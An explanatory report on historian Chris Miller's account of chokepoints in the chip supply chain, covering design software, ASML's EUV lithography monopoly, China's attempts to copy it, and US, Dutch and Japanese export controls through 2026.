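# Chris Miller on chokepoints in the chip supply chain: EUV lithography, ASML and design software

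## What does Miller mean by a chokepoint, and where are they in the chip supply chain?

Chris Miller's central argument is that advanced computer chips depend on a few companies that nobody else can replace, most of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. Miller, a historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War* (2022), calls such a point of dependence a chokepoint. He argues that a government with power over a chokepoint can limit how much computing power a rival builds, and that relying on so few companies leaves every buyer exposed if a critical supplier stops working.

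Miller came to chips from Russian history. He said in *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), an episode of the podcast EconoFact Chats, that he had wondered why the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and put the first person into space but could never master computing. He concluded that this was largely because it could not manufacture good chips. *Chip War* came out on 4 October 2022, three days before the US government announced broad export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or services abroad) on advanced chips and chipmaking tools bound for China. The book therefore describes the chokepoints just before the US government used them on that scale.

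### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Miller identifies a chokepoint by asking whether buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. In *The Risks and Rewards from International Supply Chains* (2026), another episode of the same podcast, he compared microchips with manganese, a metal that strengthens steel. A mine that produced all the world's manganese would be a chokepoint, but many countries mine it, and when one stops selling, the price rises and new mines open. When a carmaker loses a chip supplier, plenty of other firms make chips, but none can deliver that particular chip, with the software written for it, soon enough to help. Miller pointed out that carmakers left unfinished cars standing for months during the pandemic while they waited for one missing part, even though the world made more chips each year than the year before.

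Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the price rises by one per cent. Miller used the idea in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University on 26 February 2026. According to Regan (2026), in *Chips and Chokepoints*, he worried less about foreign goods that have several sources, or whose makers can easily raise output, than about semiconductors, which the United States would find far harder to make at home. Elasticity depends on the time allowed. Given twenty years and enough money, somebody can probably copy almost anything, so a chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that a buyer who loses access cannot soon find or build a substitute. Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, gives a similar definition with four conditions that must all hold: concentration, technical difficulty of substitution, importance to downstream industries, and the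 time it takes to build an alternative.

### One chip, from design to package

Miller's favourite example is the main processor in an iPhone. It carries about 15 billion transistors, the tiny switches that produce the ones and zeros of computing, on a piece of silicon the size of a fingernail. Engineers in the United States, Britain and Israel design it. They use design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), to lay out, simulate and check the chip before it is made. Three suppliers, the American firms Cadence and Synopsys and the American subsidiary of Germany's Siemens, hold about 70% of the EDA market, according to a 2022 figure in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), an industry survey from Taiwan's diplomatic missions. US companies also lead in chip design itself, with about 69% of the business in 2024, compared with 17% for Taiwanese companies and 12% for Chinese companies.

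Apple owns no chip factory, or fab, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that runs fabs to make other firms' chips. Specialists first write the design onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A flaw in a mask would appear on every chip, so inspection is important. The Machine Behind AI's online guide *Semiconductor Equipment* reports that one Japanese firm, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on the machines that inspect the most advanced masks. The blank silicon discs, or wafers, come mainly from Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan and GlobalWafers in Taiwan.

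The next step is lithography, or printing. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a second machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use EUV; older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The supply of photoresist and coating machines is nearly as concentrated. Four Japanese companies supply roughly three-quarters of high-end photoresist and almost all of the kind that EUV requires. The Machine Behind AI puts Tokyo Electron's share of the coating machines at 91%.

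Deposition tools add films of material a few atoms thick, and etching tools carve away whatever the photoresist leaves unprotected. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron lead in both kinds of tool, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031*, which lists the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura among the smaller competitors. Between steps, measuring machines check for defects, and the American firm KLA is the leading maker of these machines. Each wafer goes through a couple of thousand steps, so tiny errors add up and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

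TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the newest market shares for foundries. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the market, Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, and China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had 5.4%. Those shares cover both old and new kinds of chip. Miller puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%, but he has quoted that number steadily from 2022 to 2026, so it is best read as a round estimate.

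Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests each chip and seals it in a case. For an iPhone chip, the plant is often in Malaysia. Taiwan's ASE had 44.6% of the revenue of the ten largest packaging contractors in 2024, America's Amkor 15.2% and China's JCET 12.0%. Ordinary packaging is about the closest equivalent to manganese in this industry. AI processors need a more elaborate kind, which mounts processor and memory side by side, and TSMC's version has been scarce since 2023.

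### Why market share is a poor guide

Chokepoints are easy to miss when companies are compared only by revenue. ASML sold $27.5 billion of equipment in 2025, about a fifth of a market that TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts at $136.2 billion. Among the ten largest toolmakers in the third quarter of 2025, ASML had 25.1% of revenue and Applied Materials 19.4%, which makes the two look like near equals. But a fab that lost Applied Materials could move many of its orders to Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, with delay and expense, while a fab that lost ASML's EUV machines would have no other supplier. Lasertec is a more extreme example of a chokepoint with a small share of revenue, with 1.2% of the sales of the twenty largest toolmakers in 2024.

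China's large share of chipmaking capacity gives it no hold over the most advanced processors. China had 24% of the world's wafer-processing capacity in 2022, more than any other country, and 30% of packaging and testing, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). The capacity figure counts factories by location, regardless of who owns them.

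A review of *Chip War* in Asia Times objects that the book looks mainly at the most advanced digital chips and barely mentions branches of the industry such as power electronics, lasers and sensors, whose products come from older and far cheaper factories. The objection is fair by Miller's own test. The shortages that stopped the car factories were mostly of basic parts, and in the March 2026 interview he granted that a couple of firms also hold most of the market for many automotive and industrial chips. Still, a new factory for such chips costs a small fraction of what a leading-edge one does, so a determined government can relieve a shortage of them much sooner.

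### Why so few firms

Speaking in early 2023 to Decoder, a podcast of the technology site The Verge, Miller gave two reasons for the concentration. First, a newcomer has to spend billions of dollars before it can find out whether its product works, and few investors will fund a challenge to an established supplier on those terms. Second, a newcomer needs knowledge that no university can teach. People learn how these tools behave by building and running them: "You have to have your hands in the machine tweaking it over time." The engineers who have this knowledge already work for the leading firms.

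The two causes reinforce each other at TSMC. It makes chips for many customers, so it makes more of them than anyone else. Its engineers learn something about the process from each production run, and better processes bring in more customers. The money matters even more because the equipment becomes outdated so quickly. In a talk for the Carnegie Council (2023), Miller compared a new fab, which costs around $20 billion and is at the cutting edge for a couple of years, with an aircraft carrier, which costs about $10 billion and serves for half a century.

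Miller attributes the concentration of fabs in East Asia to tax systems in Taiwan and South Korea that favour heavy investment, and to companies there that were willing to spend on plant even when other lines of business paid better. American firms chose design because it could earn them roughly the same profit with little money up front. He thinks cheap labour is mostly not the reason for the location of modern fabs, since machines make up around 70% of a fab's lifetime cost and a machine costs the same in Arizona as in Taiwan.

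Design software fits the account less neatly because writing it doesn't require a $20 billion factory. Its suppliers are protected largely by the difficulty of switching. According to the Asia Times review, a team with a multi-year investment in Cadence's tools would lose years of effort by moving to Synopsys's, even though the two sets of tools do very similar things. So a customer can have little real choice in the short run, even with three competing suppliers.

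### Leverage and weakness

A chokepoint can be an asset or a danger, depending on who holds it and what could go wrong there. The toolmakers are an asset for Washington because American, Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that China cannot yet make, and those firms' governments can block the exports. The United States also has influence over chips it does not make. In 2022 Miller observed that most of the chips China imports fall under US export restrictions, because they were designed with American software or made with American tools. China spends about as much each year on imported chips as on imported oil.

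Taiwan's fabs are a weakness for both China and the United States. A severe earthquake, a blockade or a war could halt them. Miller told Decoder that the shock to manufacturing would be comparable to 1929. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, he put the cost at several trillion dollars and said recovery would take years because the world can build only so many chipmaking tools at a time, and the tools themselves contain chips. His case for spending money on the problem rests on expected value. If, for illustration, the loss were $3 trillion and the chance of it were 1% in any year, the expected loss would be $30 billion a year, more than the price of a new fab.

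Miller doubts the theory, held by some in Taiwan, that the fabs are a "silicon shield" because China would not attack a place it depends on. He said Germany made a similar bet on Russian gas, but Russia sacrificed its gas trade anyway.

Miller is much less worried about ASML than about TSMC, although ASML's monopoly is tighter. Asked in 2023 whether the United States should pay for a rival to ASML, he said the money would do more good elsewhere, because nobody feared that the Netherlands would stop shipping to American firms. Supply has to be concentrated for him to worry, but how much he worries depends mostly on political and physical risk.

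Miller told the Carnegie Mellon audience that no country today can produce even a moderately advanced chip on its own. The regional shares fit that claim. The United States has 68% of design software and reusable design blocks and 47% of chipmaking equipment, but only 10% of wafer-processing capacity and 3% of packaging and testing. Miller prefers to call the supply chain "international" rather than "global" because the work crosses many borders but a small number of countries decide who may take part.

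### From chip tools to AI

Miller links these chokepoints to artificial intelligence through computing power. He opened the Carnegie Mellon lecture with an answer from ChatGPT on how AI works. It covered models, data and architecture, but left out what he regards as the main driver of progress, the quantity of computing. In his account, companies train AI models in huge data centres full of graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips. Only the most advanced fabs can make those chips in volume, and only a few firms can make the tools those fabs need. A country that cannot buy the tools will struggle to make the chips, and without the chips it cannot fill the data centres. He told Decoder that the United States was trying to achieve this when it pressed the Dutch over ASML.

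Events in 2026 support the middle step in that chain, that factory output limits computing power. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects that year, most of it for AI. American AI companies had money and faced no export controls, but according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) they still could not get enough chips. In the second quarter, orders filled TSMC's production lines for the 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes. (A node is a manufacturing generation, and its number is a label that no longer measures anything on the chip.)

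Restrictions on tools, however, limit only the chips that China makes. To limit China's computing power, Washington must also restrict the finished chips that Chinese companies buy abroad. This is in some ways harder, because a processor is much easier to smuggle than a lithography machine.

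## Why does only ASML make EUV machines, and could China copy them?

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines because it kept developing them for about two decades while its rivals gave up, and because its suppliers make parts that nobody else can make. China is trying to copy the machines and has a prototype that generates EUV light, but as of December 2025 the prototype had not produced a working chip.

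### How the machine works

An EUV machine makes its light from tin. Inside a vacuum chamber, a generator releases droplets of molten tin about 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. A laser hits each droplet twice, destroying 50,000 of them every second. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), the first pulse flattens the droplet and a second, stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that electrons break away from its atoms. Miller told Decoder that the plasma reaches several hundred thousand degrees Fahrenheit. The plasma gives off the 13.5-nanometre light that the machine prints with.

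Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are coated with many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. The technology site TechSpot reports that only Zeiss, a German optics company, can make the mirrors accurately enough. One set of mirrors gathers the light and directs it onto the mask, which in an EUV machine is itself a mirror. Another set shrinks the reflected image to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer.

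Chipmakers accept this complexity because light with a shorter wavelength prints finer detail. A standard formula gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the quality of the photoresist and the design of the mask, and a lower value is better. Suppose k1 is 0.3 for both kinds of machine. Immersion DUV, the most advanced form of the older technology, passes 193-nanometre light through water and reaches an aperture of 1.35. Its smallest feature is 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33, so its smallest feature is 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its smallest feature is only 3.5 times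 smaller because its mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light. ASML's newest machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature to about 7 nanometres.

The mirrors also absorb most of the light. If light bounces 11 times on its way to the wafer and 70% of it survives each bounce, about 2% arrives. A 250-watt beam would be reduced to about 5 watts. Less light means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour, so a machine with a weak light source can be useless to a factory even if it prints perfect patterns.

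### How ASML ended up alone

In Odd Lots' *Transcript* of a 2021 podcast about ASML, Miller explained that the core technology came out of US national laboratories and that Intel and other chip firms paid for most of the work. Some people wanted to give the technology to an American company, but they could find no American lithography firm that seemed able to turn it into a product. That left Nikon of Japan and ASML. Americans already worried about depending on Japanese chip companies, so they saw ASML as less risky.

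*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Intel stepped in when the US Department of Energy stopped funding the research. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to three national laboratories. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers, though Works in Progress reports that nobody enforced the promise about components. The US government kept Japanese lithography companies out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines, and so became the only lithography toolmaker in the consortium.

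The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese suppliers had prevented robust competition in EUV. American policy therefore helped create ASML's monopoly, although nobody in Washington was planning to use it against China at the time.

Miller simplified the history when he told Odd Lots that Nikon decided in the 1990s not to commercialise EUV and that only ASML was willing to bet on it. According to VerWey, Nikon worked on EUV until 2011, alongside a competing technology that used electron beams. In 2007 Nikon reported that it would ship its first two EUV tools. It gave up because of the cost, two years after Canon. This correction strengthens Miller's case that EUV is hard to copy, since two of the world's most experienced lithography companies tried to build the machines, with support from the Japanese government, and failed.

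For much of this period ASML looked likely to fail too. A keynote speaker at a 2005 conference predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." By 2014 the industry had spent more than $20 billion on the technology, according to estimates in Works in Progress. Miller told Decoder that the outcome was very uncertain as late as 2015.

ASML could afford to continue because it was winning in older kinds of lithography. In the early 2000s Nikon tried to move to 157-nanometre light, which required lenses made from a brittle crystal. ASML kept the existing 193-nanometre light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpened the image. This technique, called immersion lithography, helped ASML win more than half of the market by 2005.

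Even so, ASML was running short of money by 2012. It sold 23% of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which also agreed to help pay for EUV research. The deal helped it buy Cymer, a San Diego company that made light sources, for $2.5 billion. Cymer's engineers had to hit the tin hard enough to make plasma without spraying so much debris that it coated the mirrors. Much of their solution was to split the laser shot into two pulses. The German company Trumpf supplied the laser. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and the first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

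### Why the suppliers are hard to replace

ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. It owns Cymer and 24.9% of the Zeiss business that makes its mirrors, and a senior figure at Trumpf has described ASML and Trumpf as practically merged. Thousands of smaller firms supply the rest.

Miller thinks managing these suppliers is ASML's hardest task. He told Odd Lots that people at the company say the same, and that they find designing any single part easier than getting thousands of firms to deliver parts that fit together and arrive on time. ASML shipped only 31 EUV machines in 2020, so a supplier of a specialised part might make only a few dozen a year, and it can't easily make more.

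Miller said that key suppliers of these parts have exclusivity agreements with ASML, so a competitor would have to build an entire supply chain of its own. On that basis, he estimated in 2021 that copying ASML's work would take a decade and "billions and billions of dollars".

### What Miller said about copying and smuggling

Miller also said in 2021 that a company that received an ASML machine would have "no idea how to produce it". He thought the danger of selling EUV machines to China was that Chinese fabs would use them to make better chips. He was much less worried that Chinese engineers would take one apart and learn to build another.

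Miller put the likelihood of China buying EUV machines through third countries at "close to zero" in a 2023 email interview with Noahpinion (*Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*). ASML makes only dozens of advanced machines a year and sells them to a handful of customers. Moving one takes several aeroplanes, and ASML's own staff work beside it in the customer's fab. He thought copying a machine would be easier than smuggling one or inventing it in the first place, but still extraordinarily difficult. Even if China had its own EUV machines within five years, he said, it would be well behind, because ASML would have moved on to a better model.

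Miller's main reason for doubting that EUV machines could be copied was reliability, which he called "a potentially fatal challenge". Suppose a machine has 100,000 parts, roughly VerWey's count, and each part fails once a year on average. Something would break about 11 times an hour. For the machine to fail only once a week, each part would have to last about 1,900 years on average. This calculation overstates the problem, because it assumes that every part failure stops the machine and that nobody replaces parts before they wear out. But it explains why a machine can work in a demonstration and still be far from useful in a factory.

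How reliable a copy must be also depends on what its owner wants it for. Miller was talking about high-volume manufacturing. TSMC has to run its machines day and night to earn back what it paid for them. But a government that wanted a limited number of AI chips at almost any price could put up with a machine that often broke down. Miller's argument is therefore a stronger reason to think China won't soon compete with ASML commercially than to think it won't make any chips with EUV.

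### The Chinese prototype

The first serious test of these claims came in December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine and had been testing it since early that year. The report relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

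According to these people, former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. Around 100 recent graduates took parts apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks. The telecoms company Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

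The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about as big as a school bus. The team made it larger to get more power after failing to match ASML's dimensions. The prototype lags behind ASML's machine mainly because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

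Reuters concluded that China might be years closer to independence in chips than analysts had expected. But the dates are not far from Miller's estimate, since a decade from 2021 ends in 2031. A first working chip also comes long before a machine that a fab can rely on. For ASML, the gap was about 11 years. Researchers in New York State made the first EUV test chips on one of its machines in 2008, and chips made with EUV did not reach customers until 2019. If China made its first chips in 2030 and then moved twice as fast as ASML, it would have a production machine around 2035.

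China could well develop an EUV machine faster than ASML did, because it knows that the technology works and roughly how. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was undoubtedly feasible and that the only question was when.

The Shenzhen team built its prototype using second-hand parts, which counts against Miller's assumption that a newcomer would need a complete supply chain of its own before making much progress. That method probably wouldn't work for a production line, which needs a steady supply of identical new components.

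News from October 2026 gives a more exact idea of the gap in light sources. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV source at a trade fair in Shanghai. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the company said that 90% of it was Chinese-made and that mass production was three to five years away. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. With the same mirrors and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer as a 250-watt one.

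The company also advertises that its light source, one component of an EUV machine, can run continuously for more than 100 hours, or a little over four days, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026).

### Did an ASML machine reach China?

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. Miller had all but ruled out that possibility. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to export an EUV machine to China.

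ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component specially designed for one. It also argued that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine unnoticed, or run it without ASML's servicing. Miller gave essentially the same reasons in 2023. Unnamed American officials said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, but they would not show Bloomberg any evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when asked whether it had proof.

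ASML was still trying to rebut the claim in July, when The Economist ran the headline *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* At the end of that month there was no public evidence that a machine had reached China, so the episode gives little reason to abandon Miller's view.

Smuggled parts are much more plausible than a smuggled machine. If Reuters' sources are right, components from ASML's older machines have reached the Shenzhen laboratory through resellers. ASML's denial could also be true, because it covers only what the company shipped. Miller's estimate of "close to zero" was for whole machines, and his reasons for it (the size, the few buyers, the staff on site) do not apply to used components.

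### What Chinese engineers could learn from a machine

Even if the American suspicion is correct, a captured machine would help China less than it might seem, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). Engineers could study individual components, speed up work on subsystems such as the light source, and see some of ASML's overall design choices, but they would not learn how to make everything work together.

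An EUV machine is difficult to copy because its parts disturb one another. The laser produces heat, and the mask shakes the machine as it accelerates back and forth. Other parts must meanwhile stay in position to within less than the width of an atom. A copied component might pass every bench test and then fail inside the machine, or make a neighboring part fail. ASML and its suppliers learned to handle these effects through decades of testing and repair, and no single engineer has all of that knowledge.

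Keeping a machine running takes similar knowledge. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. Gilli and colleagues mention an engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and so prevented a failure that would have stopped the machine.

A Chinese copy would also need its own matching photoresists, masks and inspection tools. Photoresist releases molecules when light hits it, and these can dirty the mirrors, so chemical companies have to adjust their products to the machine.

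China's experience with older machines supports this argument. Chinese fabs have used ASML's DUV machines for years, so Chinese engineers have had plenty of chances to examine them. Yet China was only beginning to produce its own immersion DUV machine in 2026, nearly two decades after the technology matured. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, reported its launch in July, and Gilli and colleagues say Chinese chipmakers were due to receive just five that year.

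The Shenzhen prototype fits their view less well. They say hiring ASML's former engineers will at best help China develop components and subsystems. But Reuters' sources said those engineers made the prototype possible, and the team has already connected a working light source to an optical system, which is a step towards integration. Its attempts to print chips should make it clearer whether it can take the remaining steps.

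Gilli and colleagues think China's most rational choice is to develop a different source of EUV light instead of copying ASML's design. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a source that uses a particle accelerator, which would replace the tin droplets and laser in ASML's machines. This source is not close to replacing ASML's machines, and it would still need compatible mirrors, masks and photoresist. But ASML has spent decades learning to make light from tin, and much of that experience would not help it build accelerators.

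## How do design software and other tools give the United States and its allies leverage?

Chip designers depend on software from three firms, and fabs depend on tools from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch companies. Governments gain leverage by requiring licences to sell these products. Washington can cut off design software almost alone, but it needs Japan and the Netherlands to cut off chipmaking tools. It also has to take into account China's own chokepoint in rare earths. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of design software, then lifted the restriction after 40 days as part of a deal to restart rare earth shipments.

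### What design software does

An engineer first describes what a circuit should do, in a language that looks like computer code. One line might specify that the chip adds two numbers at every tick of its clock and stores the result. The software simulates the description with many inputs so that engineers can find mistakes early. A synthesis program then translates the description into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each carry out one simple operation, and lists the connections between them.

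Next, the software decides where each gate goes and draws the wires, which run through a dozen or more layers above the transistors. Timing makes this hard. If a chip's clock ticks four billion times a second, a signal has a quarter of a billionth of a second to pass through all the gates and wires between one storage point and the next. One slow path among millions can make the chip produce wrong results, so the software has to speed up that path without slowing nearby paths.

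The last programs check that the finished layout matches the original circuit and follows the factory's rules, such as how close together two wires may run. An undetected mistake can delay the chip by months and require new masks that cost millions of dollars.

A rival to this software needs data from the foundries as well as good programmers. Transistors behave differently in every fab, so a foundry gives designers a kit of data and rules for each of its processes, and the software has to match that kit. Foundries and software firms prepare for a new process together, years before customers can use it. In an interview with the investment firm William Blair in about early 2023, Miller said that toolmakers, chipmakers and designers plan their research five or ten years ahead with partners they already know. Without TSMC's data, a newcomer could write an excellent program and still have no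 customers among the designers whose chips TSMC makes.

Designers also buy ready-made blocks, such as the circuit that connects a processor to memory, because those blocks have already worked in other chips. Synopsys and Cadence sell many of them, so a company that loses its software supplier may also lose access to blocks it needs for its next chip.

Miller told William Blair that three firms "based in the U.S." produce most chip design software, so American export law covers Siemens EDA as well as Synopsys and Cadence. In July 2025 the three still had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Their best-known Chinese rival, Empyrean, is strongest in analogue circuits and display panels. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes the three firms' products as far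 more versatile than Chinese ones. But Empyrean is at less of a disadvantage with chips made at SMIC, which has good reason to share its process data with a Chinese supplier.

### The American and Japanese toolmakers

Miller counts five leading toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The last four matter more to China because it has no EUV machines. A fab can print finer features with older DUV machines by multi-patterning, which builds up one layer through several exposures or process cycles. Each extra cycle needs more deposition and etching, so a fab without EUV depends more on the companies that make tools for those steps.

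Measurement tools matter because errors accumulate. If a chip goes through 2,000 steps and each step ruins one chip in 10,000, about 18% of the chips will fail. If each step ruins one in 1,000, about 86% will fail. To find the step causing the failures, engineers need machines that can detect defects a few nanometres wide.

In his 2023 interview with Noahpinion, Miller said China was behind, often far behind, in deposition, etching and measurement tools, though lithography was probably the hardest to copy. By July 2025 he put Chinese toolmakers roughly ten years behind ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to a summary of another interview, TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). He also said that China had provided about half of the big toolmakers' revenue the year before. Those companies could therefore lose a lot of revenue when their governments restrict sales.

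### How Washington reached a factory in Taiwan

Export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad. According to ESD Alliance (2026), the trade body for design-software companies, a foreign product can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or machine that is itself such a product. The rule then applies if the product is going to certain buyers, uses or countries.

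Huawei was the first big test of this leverage. In 2019 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which required suppliers to get a licence to sell it American goods. But Huawei designed its own phone processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so the chips never passed through the United States. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed with American software or technology, and to chips that foreign fabs made from its designs with American tools. In August it added chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei could not buy those instead. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

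*Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains*, a study of the case, identifies design software and chipmaking tools as the two chokepoints that Washington tried to use. TSMC had little choice but to comply, because it could not run its fabs without American tools and Huawei, though a large customer, was only one of many.

The rule works only if the foundry knows who its customer is. In 2024, investigators found that a network of shell companies had bought several million chips from TSMC, apparently for Huawei. According to TBPN Digest, Miller said the number surprised him because people had expected thousands of smuggled chips at most.

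### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

The number of governments that must agree to block sales depends on the product. If the United States alone stopped selling etching tools, Chinese fabs could turn to Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Dutch government can block sales of EUV machines on its own.

*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) reports that the Netherlands approved a licence to export EUV technology to China in 2018, and that the US government objected. The licence lapsed before any machine was shipped, and the Dutch government has declined to issue another since 2019. Michiel Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Fortune (2021) that the United States had blocked the exports because it feared China would copy the technology. Miller worried more about the chips China would make with the machines.

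On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the tools for making them. It also barred Americans, including the engineers who install and repair tools, from supporting certain Chinese fabs without a licence. The rules left American toolmakers at a disadvantage, since their foreign competitors could still sell to many of the same customers. *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese* (Meyer, 2023) reported that by the end of January 2023 ASML was about to be included in the restrictions. Japan's rules took effect that July and covered 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for deposition and etching. Dutch rules followed in September and required licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines.

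Washington had legal as well as diplomatic leverage over ASML. American export controls cover chips made abroad with American tools, and they can also cover ASML's machines because these contain American parts, such as the EUV light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Normally, the controls apply to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, so a $100 million machine with $15 million of such parts would not be covered. In October 2023 the United States cut that threshold to zero for certain lithography machines, so that a single controlled part was enough. It exempted machines that the exporting country already controlled, which gave the Dutch a reason to keep their rules in line with American ones.

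This hold has limits, because if Washington stopped the supply of American parts to ASML, it would also cut off the machines that Intel and TSMC need. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue in a legal study of the chip war that ASML also gives Europe great leverage of its own. Miller told Noahpinion that the United States could not stop China from catching up or protect its supply of Taiwanese chips without help from its allies.

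Miller also sees more continuity in American policy than the change of presidents suggests. In an Odd Lots interview after the October 2022 rules came out, he distinguished Donald Trump's tweets from the work of national security officials, who he thought had been moving in the same direction since late in Barack Obama's presidency. The record up to 2023 supports him, since Trump's first administration acted against Huawei and pressed the Dutch over EUV, and Joe Biden's extended both policies. The record since 2025 fits less well, because Trump's second administration has repeatedly imposed restrictions and then relaxed them.

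### Forty days without design software

The clearest example began in April 2025, when China introduced export controls on certain rare earths during a tariff fight with the United States. Rare earths are a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and in many other products. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the European Union's security research institute, EUISS, says that Beijing sharply reduced exports of rare earths, germanium and other critical materials during the year. In June the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said China had "cornered the market" in rare earths. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes this remark as evidence of the administration's reasoning.

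On 23 May the US Commerce Department told Cadence and Siemens by letter that they now needed a licence to supply a broad category of design software and technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. Such letters usually name particular buyers, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). These covered all of China, on the basis that software sent anywhere in the country might reach the military.

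Chinese companies could keep using the copies already installed on their computers, but the suppliers could no longer provide updates, patches or other services. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) said that Siemens had restricted access to the affected products. Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. Such a cut-off would hurt more with time, as licences ran out and foundries updated their processes.

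In June the two governments reached a deal under which China would ease its curbs on critical minerals and the United States would remove some export controls. On 2 July the Commerce Department withdrew the letters with immediate effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The letter to Cadence had cited an unacceptable risk of military use. Nothing suggests that this risk had changed 40 days later, so the restriction looks much more like a bargaining counter than a security measure.

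The outcome may show that China's hold on rare earths forced Washington to retreat, or that the American restriction on design software worked, since China's controls came first and the restriction helped to get them eased. Both readings are probably partly right, and on either one each side had leverage over the other.

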